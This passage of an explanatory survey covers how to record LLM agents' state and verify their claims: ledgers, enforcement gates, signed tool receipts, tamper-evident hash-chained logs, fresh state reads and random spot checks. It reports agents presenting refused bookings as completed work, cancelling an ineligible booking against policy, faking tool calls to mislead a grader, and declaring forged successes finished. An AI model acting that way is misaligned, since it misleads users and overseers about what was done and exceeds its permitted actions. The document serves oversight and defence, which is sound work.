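The wording of a record also mattered. When software added the five most similar earlier exchanges word for word, success on ten-step plans rose from 0.38 to 0.67. Adding short factual statements from a memory system called Mem0 raised it only to 0.43, an increase that could be due to chance. In 28 of the 66 turns where the agent repeated a step despite having these statements, the statements listed that step as completed, with its reference number.

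### What reasoning and a clear rule change

When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each reply, its score with only the transcript rose from 0.38 to 0.80. On ten-step plans, no form of the record was then significantly better than the next weaker one. On fifteen-step plans with more dependencies, the checklist still raised success from 0.63 to 0.88.

Reasoning helped this much only when the user's plan included an instruction to do each step once. Without that instruction, Qwen3-235B scored 0.29 with only the transcript, even when it reasoned. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in all 32 episodes with reasoning and the instruction, and in 16 of them without the instruction. For a capable model that reasons, one clear instruction may help as much as a separate state record, at least on tasks of this length.

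### Refusals that look like success

The gate could itself cause false reports. At first, it notified the agent of a refused booking only at the start of the next turn, after the user had already read the agent's reply. Of 86 refused bookings by Qwen3.6-35B, 70 came with replies that looked like reports of completed work. The gate kept the project's record correct, but these replies would have misled the user into thinking the work was done.

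The researchers then had the software report each refusal before the agent finished its reply. None of the next 89 replies presented refused work as done, and the success rate stayed about the same. Developers who add a gate therefore need to check what the agent tells people after a refusal, because a test of the final database would not cover it.

### When enforcement pays

Zhang and colleagues also tested a gate on the airline tasks of τ²-Bench. They had the model turn the airline's policy into rules, and software checked each proposed change against these rules and the current database. With this gate, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.54. Showing the agent the relevant state and rules instead gave 0.52, and warning it once but letting it go ahead if it repeated the call gave 0.49. These three scores are too close to rank.

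The number of rule-breaking changes differed more clearly. In 100 episodes, the agent made 26 without help, 8 with warnings, 4 when it saw the state, and none with the gate. In one episode with warnings, the agent acknowledged that a booking didn't qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it as a "goodwill gesture" because the simulated customer had mentioned a colleague's promise. The gate made no significant difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely tried to break the rules.

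Enforcement lowered scores on PM-Bench, where an agent works through a simulated week and has to recognise from ordinary text when it is time to act on an earlier intention. Deciding whether an intention is due takes judgement, so a list of completed steps can't settle it. Qwen3-235B scored 0.77 when it was shown the record and between 0.70 and 0.72 with gates that could refuse its choices. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 with only the transcript and 0.55 when a gate enforced another model call's answer about what was due. In each run, that gate refused about 22 of the agent's choices, 17 of which were right.

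On PM-Bench, the record kept by software also beat the agent's own list, which it did not do in the purchasing task. An agent can record its own actions fairly well, but Zhang and colleagues think the list missed updates that the agent had no direct way to see.

### Beliefs that a model writes

Much of what an agent needs to know doesn't come as database fields, so some systems have a model write the record. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the model propose entries of five types, including user preferences and the agent's own judgements. Software checks each proposal against fixed rules and links entries to the original tool results. In the paper's example, a user has booked hotel A for 200 dollars, and the price of hotel B drops to 160. An agent that reopens the linked cancellation terms finds an 80-dollar fee, so switching would cost 240 dollars in total. Compared with keeping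 the full history, FlowState raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average pass rate on two sets of customer-service tasks by about 14 percentage points and used 40.6% fewer tokens. An overseer can follow the links from a judgement to its evidence, but the model still makes the judgement.

In Luo and colleagues' system, the agent's written beliefs, described in the first section, also list what it still needs to find out and do. A second call to the same model, the Belief Sentinel, checks each new draft for contradictions, and the agent revises the draft before using it. Separate checks detect when the agent has stopped making progress and steer it towards a different action.

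With Qwen3.7-Plus, this raised success in the ALFWorld household simulation from 62.7% to 88.8%. Without the contradiction check, success was 73.9%. In a test on diagnosing computer failures, accuracy rose from 24.3% to 38.8%, but token use rose about fivefold, with the Sentinel alone using more than twice as many tokens as the original agent. Because the Sentinel runs on the same model, it may misread the same things the agent does. It would also accept "412 dollars refunded" after the wrapper's false reply, as would a judge that reads only the transcript.

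A written belief can also include how sure the agent is. In *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026), one model writes separate claims about the world, each with a label on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model chooses actions from the goal, these claims and the latest observation, without seeing the history. The researchers trained both models together on text adventure games. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the pair solved an average of 79.3% of games, compared with 74.0% for a model trained to act directly on the history. With only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown", the rate fell to 65.3%.

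Prose summaries did much worse, at 45.3%, but the researchers had not trained the summarising model alongside the acting model. A closer comparison is a version that kept the labelled claims but left the model writing them untrained. That version solved 56.7%, so the format probably accounts for about 11 points of the difference, and joint training for much of the rest.

To test the labels, Singh and colleagues turned each one into a probability $p_i$ and compared it with whether the claim was true ($y_i = 1$) or false ($y_i = 0$). The Brier score is the average squared error:

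$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A score of zero is perfect, and a model that always answered 50% would score 0.25. The score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. These probabilities were therefore still less accurate on average than a constant 50%, although the paper describes 0.28 as well below the chance level of 0.25. Part of the problem may be that the conversion gives "unknown" a probability of about zero, which treats it as "certainly false". A model also judged which claims were true. The labels evidently helped the second model choose actions, but an overseer has little reason from these figures to read the labels as probabilities.

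### Predictions logged in advance

An agent that writes down a belief after seeing a result can fit the belief to the result. The household agents in the seventh section may have done this. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) prevents this by having software log the prediction before the agent acts.

Suppose an agent in a puzzle game suspects that clicking a red square moves a blue one. It records this as a proposal, along with a prediction, and then clicks. Software compares the screen before and after, and accepts the rule as tested only if the change matches the prediction. The model can't edit the accepted beliefs, and the software accepts its claim to have reached a goal only when logged events meet a fixed condition.

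A correct prediction may still be weak evidence. If an agent's theory is that the passenger's refund went through, a matching observation multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by

$$\frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{refund})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{no refund})}$$

With the first section's made-up numbers, correctly predicting that the refund tool will return "accepted" multiplies the odds by only 1.65 (0.99 / 0.60), while correctly predicting that the payment records will show the refund multiplies them by 99. Arjmandi acknowledges that wrong theories can pass if the tests don't separate them from better ones.

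In 52 runs on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the design has not yet helped any agent complete a level. The comparison agents failed too, so we can't tell whether the strict rules for accepting beliefs made success harder.

Arjmandi reports that agents followed their plans throughout when software stored the plan, and abandoned them at every measured step when it didn't. This is less informative than it sounds, because agents in the runs without a stored plan never saw the plan they were measured against. Software worked out in the background what that plan would have been.

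### How a ledger can be wrong

A ledger can lack an important fact. If the airline's booking record contains only the total refund, a ledger built from it can't show that the gift card received nothing. LedgerAgent's gate is also limited to 28 checks across three domains, and it doesn't treat a missing record as a violation unless a rule calls for explicit evidence. When a model extracts the rules or steps, it may leave something out. In the purchasing task, the gate wrongly blocked a step 35 times across 1,280 episodes. In 16 of these cases, the model had failed to copy a step's code, which made that step and any that depended on it impossible to complete. In another 15, it had left a cancelled step on the list of prerequisites.

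Simple checks can catch some of these gaps. Zhang and colleagues wrote one that looks for empty codes, leftover cancelled steps and circular dependencies without using the right answer. It flagged every episode in which the gate had wrongly blocked a step. A developer could have the gate advise the agent in flagged episodes instead of refusing its bookings.

Outside changes can make a ledger wrong even when the agent and the software make no mistakes. LedgerAgent's entries describe the world at the last lookup, so if someone reverses the gift-card payment ten minutes later, the ledger won't show it. Marking superseded facts, as StateMem does, helps only if the system receives information about the change. LedgerAgent also deliberately leaves an entry out of date after the agent's own change, until the next lookup. An overseer therefore needs to know when the agent last looked up the record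 behind each entry, and whether anyone, including the agent, has acted on that record since.

The software may also attach a correct fact to the wrong thing. In one of Arjmandi's runs, the log attributed 96 results to the wrong objects because a bug credited each click to the first object whose area contained it instead of the smallest one. Zhang and colleagues caused similar errors by having another model reword the user's requests. The accuracy of the call that matched requests to steps fell only from 100% to 97.6%. But when the call matched a request for "the major equipment acquisition" to the wrong piece of equipment, the software told the agent that a step was finished or blocked when it was due, and the agent skipped it. On fifteen-step plans, success fell from 0.92 to 0.58 with instructions and from 1.00 to 0.78 with the gate. Agents that had only the transcript or the checklist did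 about as well as before.

These errors are more dangerous the more strongly the ledger controls the agent. In a further test, randomly corrupting the gate's state reduced success from 0.98 to 0.72 at about 0.8 errors per episode, and to 0.06 at about 6.5. The worst error was a false DONE, which marks an unfinished step as finished. All 12 episodes in which this was the only error failed, because the agent relied on the record and skipped the step. None of the 16 episodes whose only error was a missing prerequisite failed.

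The log of accepted bookings was still intact, and the researchers calculated that rebuilding the list of finished steps from it would have corrected 409 of the 417 decisions that the errors had changed. This repair requires an unaltered log, which signed receipts are meant to provide.

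## What evidence should overseers check instead of the agent's word?

The airline may be able to prove that the agent called the refund tool, that the tool returned "refunded: 412.00", or that the gift-card service issued 112 dollars. Proving one of these facts doesn't prove the others. The table ranks kinds of evidence by how much they prove.

| What the evidence proves | Evidence in the airline example | What could still be wrong |
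|---|---|---|
| The agent made a call | A record of the refund call and its inputs | The call may have failed |
| The tool returned a result | A record of the tool's reply | The reply may be false |
| The world changed | The gift-card service's own records from before and after the call | Someone may reverse the payment |
| The change lasted | The same records on the day the money is due | The agent may have missed part of the request |
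| The agent did everything the passenger asked and nothing else | A comparison of her request with every booking and payment that changed | The written version of the request may leave something out |

Software running alongside the agent can record calls and replies automatically. The other kinds of evidence take more work because someone has to query the outside service, wait, or write down exactly what the request required.

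### Receipts for tool calls

A *receipt* is a record of a tool call and its result, made by software the agent does not control. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) describes a system that writes receipts and checks the agent's claims against them.

1. The agent requests a call, and the system's software runs it.
2. The software writes a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short digest, like the MD5 digest in the fourth section, that changes completely if the text changes at all. The receipt also lists the number of results and some key facts, such as senders' names or prices.
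3. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
4. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's ID. It writes its answer and tags each claim with a receipt and a type, such as direct tool output, inference or "nothing found".
5. The software looks up each receipt and compares it with the claim. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt lists three, the software flags the claim. For an inference, it checks only that the underlying facts appear in the receipt.
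6. The user sees the answer with a label for how well the receipts support it.

The signature is an HMAC, a hash that also depends on the secret key:

$$\text{HMAC}_{\text{key}}(\text{ID},\ \text{tool},\ \text{input hash},\ \text{output hash},\ \text{time})$$

Without the signing key, the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. The signature formula leaves out the number of results and the key facts, although the paper states that changing the number would invalidate the signature. Anyone able to edit stored receipts could therefore change these fields unnoticed, unless an auditor recomputed them from the original output. Signing every field would make such changes detectable from the receipt itself.

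Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system caught 91% of the errors, raised false alarms in 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging differences caught 45%. The system did best on references to calls that never happened (94%) and worst on sources the agent never opened (78%). The six kinds of error appeared equally often, so their detection rates should average 91%, but they average 87%, and Basu does not explain the difference.

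Matching claims to receipts is harder with real replies. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a similar system that signs receipts in a separate process and doesn't accept a failed call as support for a claim of success. On 60 replies from live agents, it flagged 25 of the 26 with unsupported claims, but also 13 of the 34 sound ones. Seven of these false alarms came from sentences that honestly reported a failed attempt. Using such alarms as a training signal could teach agents to stop admitting failure.

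A valid receipt also doesn't prove that the evidence supports the claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tie the exact words of a claim to a passage in a source and to the steps that produced the claim. When they swapped parts between records, their software detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. But a simple check for shared words accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it. An agent could attach a genuine receipt for the gift-card lookup to the sentence "your gift card has been refunded", so someone would still have to read the lookup's result.

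### Who signs the receipt

In these designs, the company that runs the agent usually controls the signing key, so a passenger in a dispute with the airline would have to trust the airline's own receipts. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving the request sign instead. The gift-card service would sign for its own part of the refund, and the faulty wrapper could not produce that signature. The missing receipt would reveal the problem even though the wrapper had reported success.

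This would require every service an agent uses to issue receipts, and it remains a proposal. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, requires receipts to include the identity of any human approver, the policy decision and the outcome. It also requires receipts for actions the system refused. These fields would help establish who was responsible for a refund, but the specification does not show that receipts reduce false reports in practice.

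### Logs that reveal tampering

A signature protects a single receipt, but it doesn't reveal that someone has deleted another one. This matters because people may want to hide a mistake and because, as the sixth section described, agents have faked tool calls to mislead a grader. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, link the entries of a log with a *hash chain*. Each entry $e_i$ contains the hash of the entry before it:

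$$\text{prev}_i = H(e_{i-1})$$

Suppose entry 50 records that the gift card is on hold, and someone changes it to "refunded". The hash of entry 50 no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. To hide the change, they have to rewrite entry 51, which changes its hash too, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log can do this, so an overseer also needs a copy of a later hash somewhere that person can't reach.

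The Flight Recorder therefore divides the log into groups of, say, 100 entries. It builds a Merkle tree for each group by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole group. An auditor can confirm that an entry belongs to a group of 100 using about seven other hashes, without seeing the other entries. The system combines each group's hash with the previous group's and publishes the result on a public blockchain, which the operator can't rewrite.

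The researchers tampered with logs in four ways, at ten positions each. The table shows how often each version of the system detected it.

| Tampering | Hash chain | With group hashes | With published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

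The hash chain alone missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. It also couldn't detect a second version of the log, because each version was internally consistent.

The full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per entry. The researchers estimate that publishing hashes for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network. They think a hash chain and storage that nobody can overwrite are enough for a company that only audits itself. A blockchain becomes useful when organisations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral record keeper.

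This design has had little testing with real agents. The tampering tests used artificial logs, and the researchers replayed only 38 real agent actions, to measure speed and storage. The system also can't detect an action that bypasses the recorder, and anyone who takes over the machine can add false entries from then on.

### When the reply is forged

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a website misleads them. Browser agents attempted 519 tasks on seven websites, once on the normal site and once with an added obstacle such as a delay, a decoy record or a false success message. Software scored each run by checking the site's final database.

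In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. The agent submitted the return and received a forged reply with HTTP code 200, the standard code for a successful request. The shop's records had not changed, but the agent declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order's status. On the normal site, it completed the same task correctly.

Six agents that read pages as text failed 70% of their 504 runs with forged success replies. Some of those runs would have failed anyway, since the agents also failed many tasks on the normal sites. The next table covers the runs with any kind of obstacle.

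| Agent | Share of declared completions that had failed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85% |

The Gemini and GPT agents declared nearly every run finished, so their declarations were almost no help in judging whether the task had succeeded. The two Claude agents declared only about 65% of runs finished, but their declarations were no more reliable than those of the better Gemini and GPT agents. The researchers had deliberately made the sites difficult, so agents should do better on ordinary ones. People could usually work around the obstacles, which lowered their first-attempt success rate by 10 percentage points on 140 of the tasks, compared with 18 to 28 points for the six agents on the full set.

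A receipt system would have recorded the forged reply to the return request with a valid signature, and a hash chain would have preserved it. Maxwell acknowledges that a server that falsely reports success produces a validly signed false receipt. Yin and colleagues recommend that agents read the relevant state again before declaring a task finished.

### How to make a fresh read

Checking a system's state after the agent acts is most useful if the overseer also knows the state beforehand. If the passenger's gift card already held 112 dollars before the refund, a balance of 112 dollars afterwards doesn't show that the refund went through. The tests in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) query the business software both before and after the agent works, so that an agent can't pass by doing nothing.

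The check also has to cover everything that should have changed. To catch incomplete invoices like those in the fifth section, Mansoor and colleagues check the invoice number and amount, not just whether an invoice exists. Their checks can return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false", because a slow database may not show a change yet. If the reply to a payment request is unclear, the software waits, checks, and repeats the payment only if the check returns "false". Each request also carries a key that lets the server recognise and ignore duplicates. In simulated tests with planted faults, this approach reduced duplicate actions while success rates stayed about the same.

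A check that covers only the requested changes can miss extra ones. Yin and colleagues found that in 18% of the text-based agents' failures, the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) compares what a request wrote with what someone had approved. In its tests, a database accepted every transaction that had an unapproved extra write or a missing statement, because a database only checks that a transaction is valid.

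The agent can make these reads itself, but it may skip them or misread the results. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, assign them to a separate program that can read the system but not change it. They tested agents on a real data service that spans several sites. In one task, an agent had to copy a file to another site within 30 seconds and confirm that it had arrived. The program compared the file's size at that site with the expected size every three seconds until the deadline. The agent did not write this condition and never saw the results.

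The agents missed the deadline in 23 of 56 runs, even though the researchers had added no fault. Some agents gave the site's ordinary name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the request and its status indicators stayed normal, but the file didn't move.

In further runs, the program withheld the agent's completion report until it had confirmed the result. If the agent had used the wrong identifier, the system gave it the right one and let it try again. If the service was slow, the system waited. Every run without an added fault then ended in a confirmed completion. When the researchers added a delay longer than the deadline, runs ended as "unverified" if the program could not confirm them, and no later observation contradicted a completion the program had accepted.

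The program can check only the condition it is given. A corrupted file of the right size would pass this test, so the person who writes the condition has to anticipate corruption.

### Checks at milestones

In a long episode, a check at the end may come too late because many steps may already depend on an earlier mistake. *StructAgent*, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), divides a computer task into smaller goals and keeps each one "pending" until a verifier finds evidence that the agent has reached it. The verifier can check files, web addresses and the state of programs as well as the screen.

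In one run, an agent had to save an image from a document and set it as the desktop wallpaper. The agent appeared to export the image, but the verifier didn't find the file and kept the goal pending. The agent moved on to setting the wallpaper only after the verifier had found the image on the disk.

In the final check of 354 runs, this verifier accepted 81% of the runs that had succeeded, compared with 67% for one that looked only at screenshots. But the published scores imply that more than a quarter of the runs it accepted had failed. A review of 83 failed runs attributed 30% of them mainly to the verifier, which sometimes accepted weak evidence or missed that a later action had undone finished work. Overseers therefore need to recheck important milestones at the end, even if they passed earlier.

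### Choosing what to check

An agent may hold hundreds of beliefs about the world, and checking each one before every action would take too long. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, tested a method called EnvProbe for choosing which belief to check. It gives each belief $i$ a score between 0 and 1 on four measures and adds them up:

$$\rho_i = c_i + d_i + s_i + u_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the belief's importance to the task, $d_i$ is how much the next action depends on it, $s_i$ is how long ago the agent last checked it, and $u_i$ is the agent's reported uncertainty about it. The agent checks the belief with the highest score if that score is above a threshold and the agent has checks left in its budget.

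Suppose the airline's agent is about to tell the passenger that she has received her refund. With invented scores, the refund status might get 1.0 for importance, 1.0 for dependence, 0.2 for age and 0.05 for uncertainty, for a total of 2.25. Her seat preference might get 0.1, 0, 1.0 and 0.6, for a total of 1.7. EnvProbe would check the refund status even though the agent is almost sure of it, whereas a method that used only the agent's uncertainty would check the seat preference.

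In a simulated world of tools that depend on one another, agents with EnvProbe ended with 43% of their beliefs correct, compared with 31% for agents that checked at regular intervals. Choosing what to check by importance and dependence alone raised this to 49%. An agent's own uncertainty is a poor guide to what to check because the agent can be confident about its errors. In the worlds where objects moved or routes changed, EnvProbe's advantage over regular checks was only about 4 percentage points.

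This is weak evidence for any particular formula. The model was GPT-4o mini, the worlds were simple, and more than half the beliefs were still wrong at the end. According to the appendix, none of EnvProbe's checks in the tool world corrected a wrong belief, because of problems with the scoring there. The researchers also point out that each check uses a step the agent could have used for its task. Removing uncertainty from the score made the agents' beliefs more accurate but lowered their success rate from 20.5% to 8.2%. If a separate program makes the reads, they don't use up the agent's steps.

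### Spot checks

Programs can check the status of a payment, but they can't check every sentence an agent writes. A person or a model judge may need to compare a claim such as "I explained the cancellation fee" with the transcript. If people can't check every claim, they can check a random sample.

Suppose that a share $f$ of an agent's claims is false, that errors are independent, and that a check always recognises a false claim. The chance that $n$ random checks find at least one is

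$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 5% of an agent's claims are false, 45 checks give about a 90% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only 1% are false, it takes 230 checks to have the same chance. If 5% are false but each check detects only 80% of false claims, 45 checks give an 84% chance of finding one.

Such a sample can reveal a problem, but it doesn't remove it. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, checking 45 claims will catch about two of the false ones on average and leave the rest in place. Finding no errors in 45 checks also doesn't show that the agent makes none, since with a 5% error rate all 45 would still come up clean about one time in ten.

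False claims also tend to occur in clusters, because one wrong belief can affect everything the agent writes afterwards. Suppose the 1,000 claims come from 100 conversations with ten claims each, and all 50 false claims are in five of those conversations. The error rate is still 5%, but an overseer who picks five whole conversations at random and checks all 50 claims in them has only about a 23% chance of finding an error. The claims in each conversation are either all true or all false, so the overseer learns nothing more from a conversation after checking one of its claims.

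Checking one random claim in each of 45 conversations restores the probability to about 90% or slightly more. Overseers should also spread the sample over time, since a gift-card service failure could make every refund report false for one afternoon and none the next day. They should choose the claims themselves, after the agent has written them, so that the agent can't take more care over the ones they will check.

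### A schedule for the airline

Suppose a storm closes an airport, and the agent has to take several hundred steps to cancel bookings and refund 60 passengers, some of whom paid partly with gift cards. The following schedule is one way to combine these kinds of evidence, though no study has tested it as a whole.

| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| At the start | Software saves the status of each booking, the amount paid by each method and any earlier refunds |
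| Before each cancellation or refund | Software reads the booking and the current policy again, confirms that nobody has already refunded it, and blocks the action if a rule forbids it |
| After each refund | A separate program queries each payment service directly, without using the wrapper, until it gets a clear answer or reaches a deadline |
| After each passenger | The system marks the case as finished only if every payment matches the request and nothing else has changed |
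| Before compaction or a handover | Software compares the agent's summary with the receipts and adds a list of everything still unconfirmed |
| Before each message to a passenger | Software checks again every payment that the message mentions |
| After seven business days | The program looks up each refund again to see whether anyone has reversed it |
| Every month | Staff check one random claim in each of 45 or more conversations |

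Cancellations and refunds need the strictest checks beforehand because they are hard to undo. If the agent cancels the wrong booking, someone else may take the seat before anyone notices. A wrong draft message does little harm if someone corrects it before it is sent. Lookups that only help the agent plan don't need a separate check unless an important action depends on them.

Handovers to another agent or a human need their own check, and so does compaction, because a summary can leave out unfinished work. In the airline's case, the summary might read "all refunds processed" while the attached list shows the passenger's $112 gift-card refund on hold. The next agent or employee should check the refund's current status before acting on it, because it may have changed since the handover.

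The schedule also affects what the agent may write. If the payment records confirm the card refund and show the gift card on hold, the agent can report that 300 dollars is on its way and 112 dollars is awaiting review. If the gift-card service doesn't respond before the deadline, the agent should write that it has requested the refund, not made it. Even a confirmed payment may take up to seven business days to reach her.

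If 60 passengers have two payment methods each, the airline needs at most 120 payment lookups after the refunds, plus the repeats. A program can do them all without another model call, so the airline doesn't need to check only a sample. Its staff can review the cases the program marked "unknown" and the claims that no database can confirm.

The payment service's records can also be wrong, and then the airline's checks will all match but still miss the error. The message should therefore include instructions for the passenger to check the gift card's balance herself.
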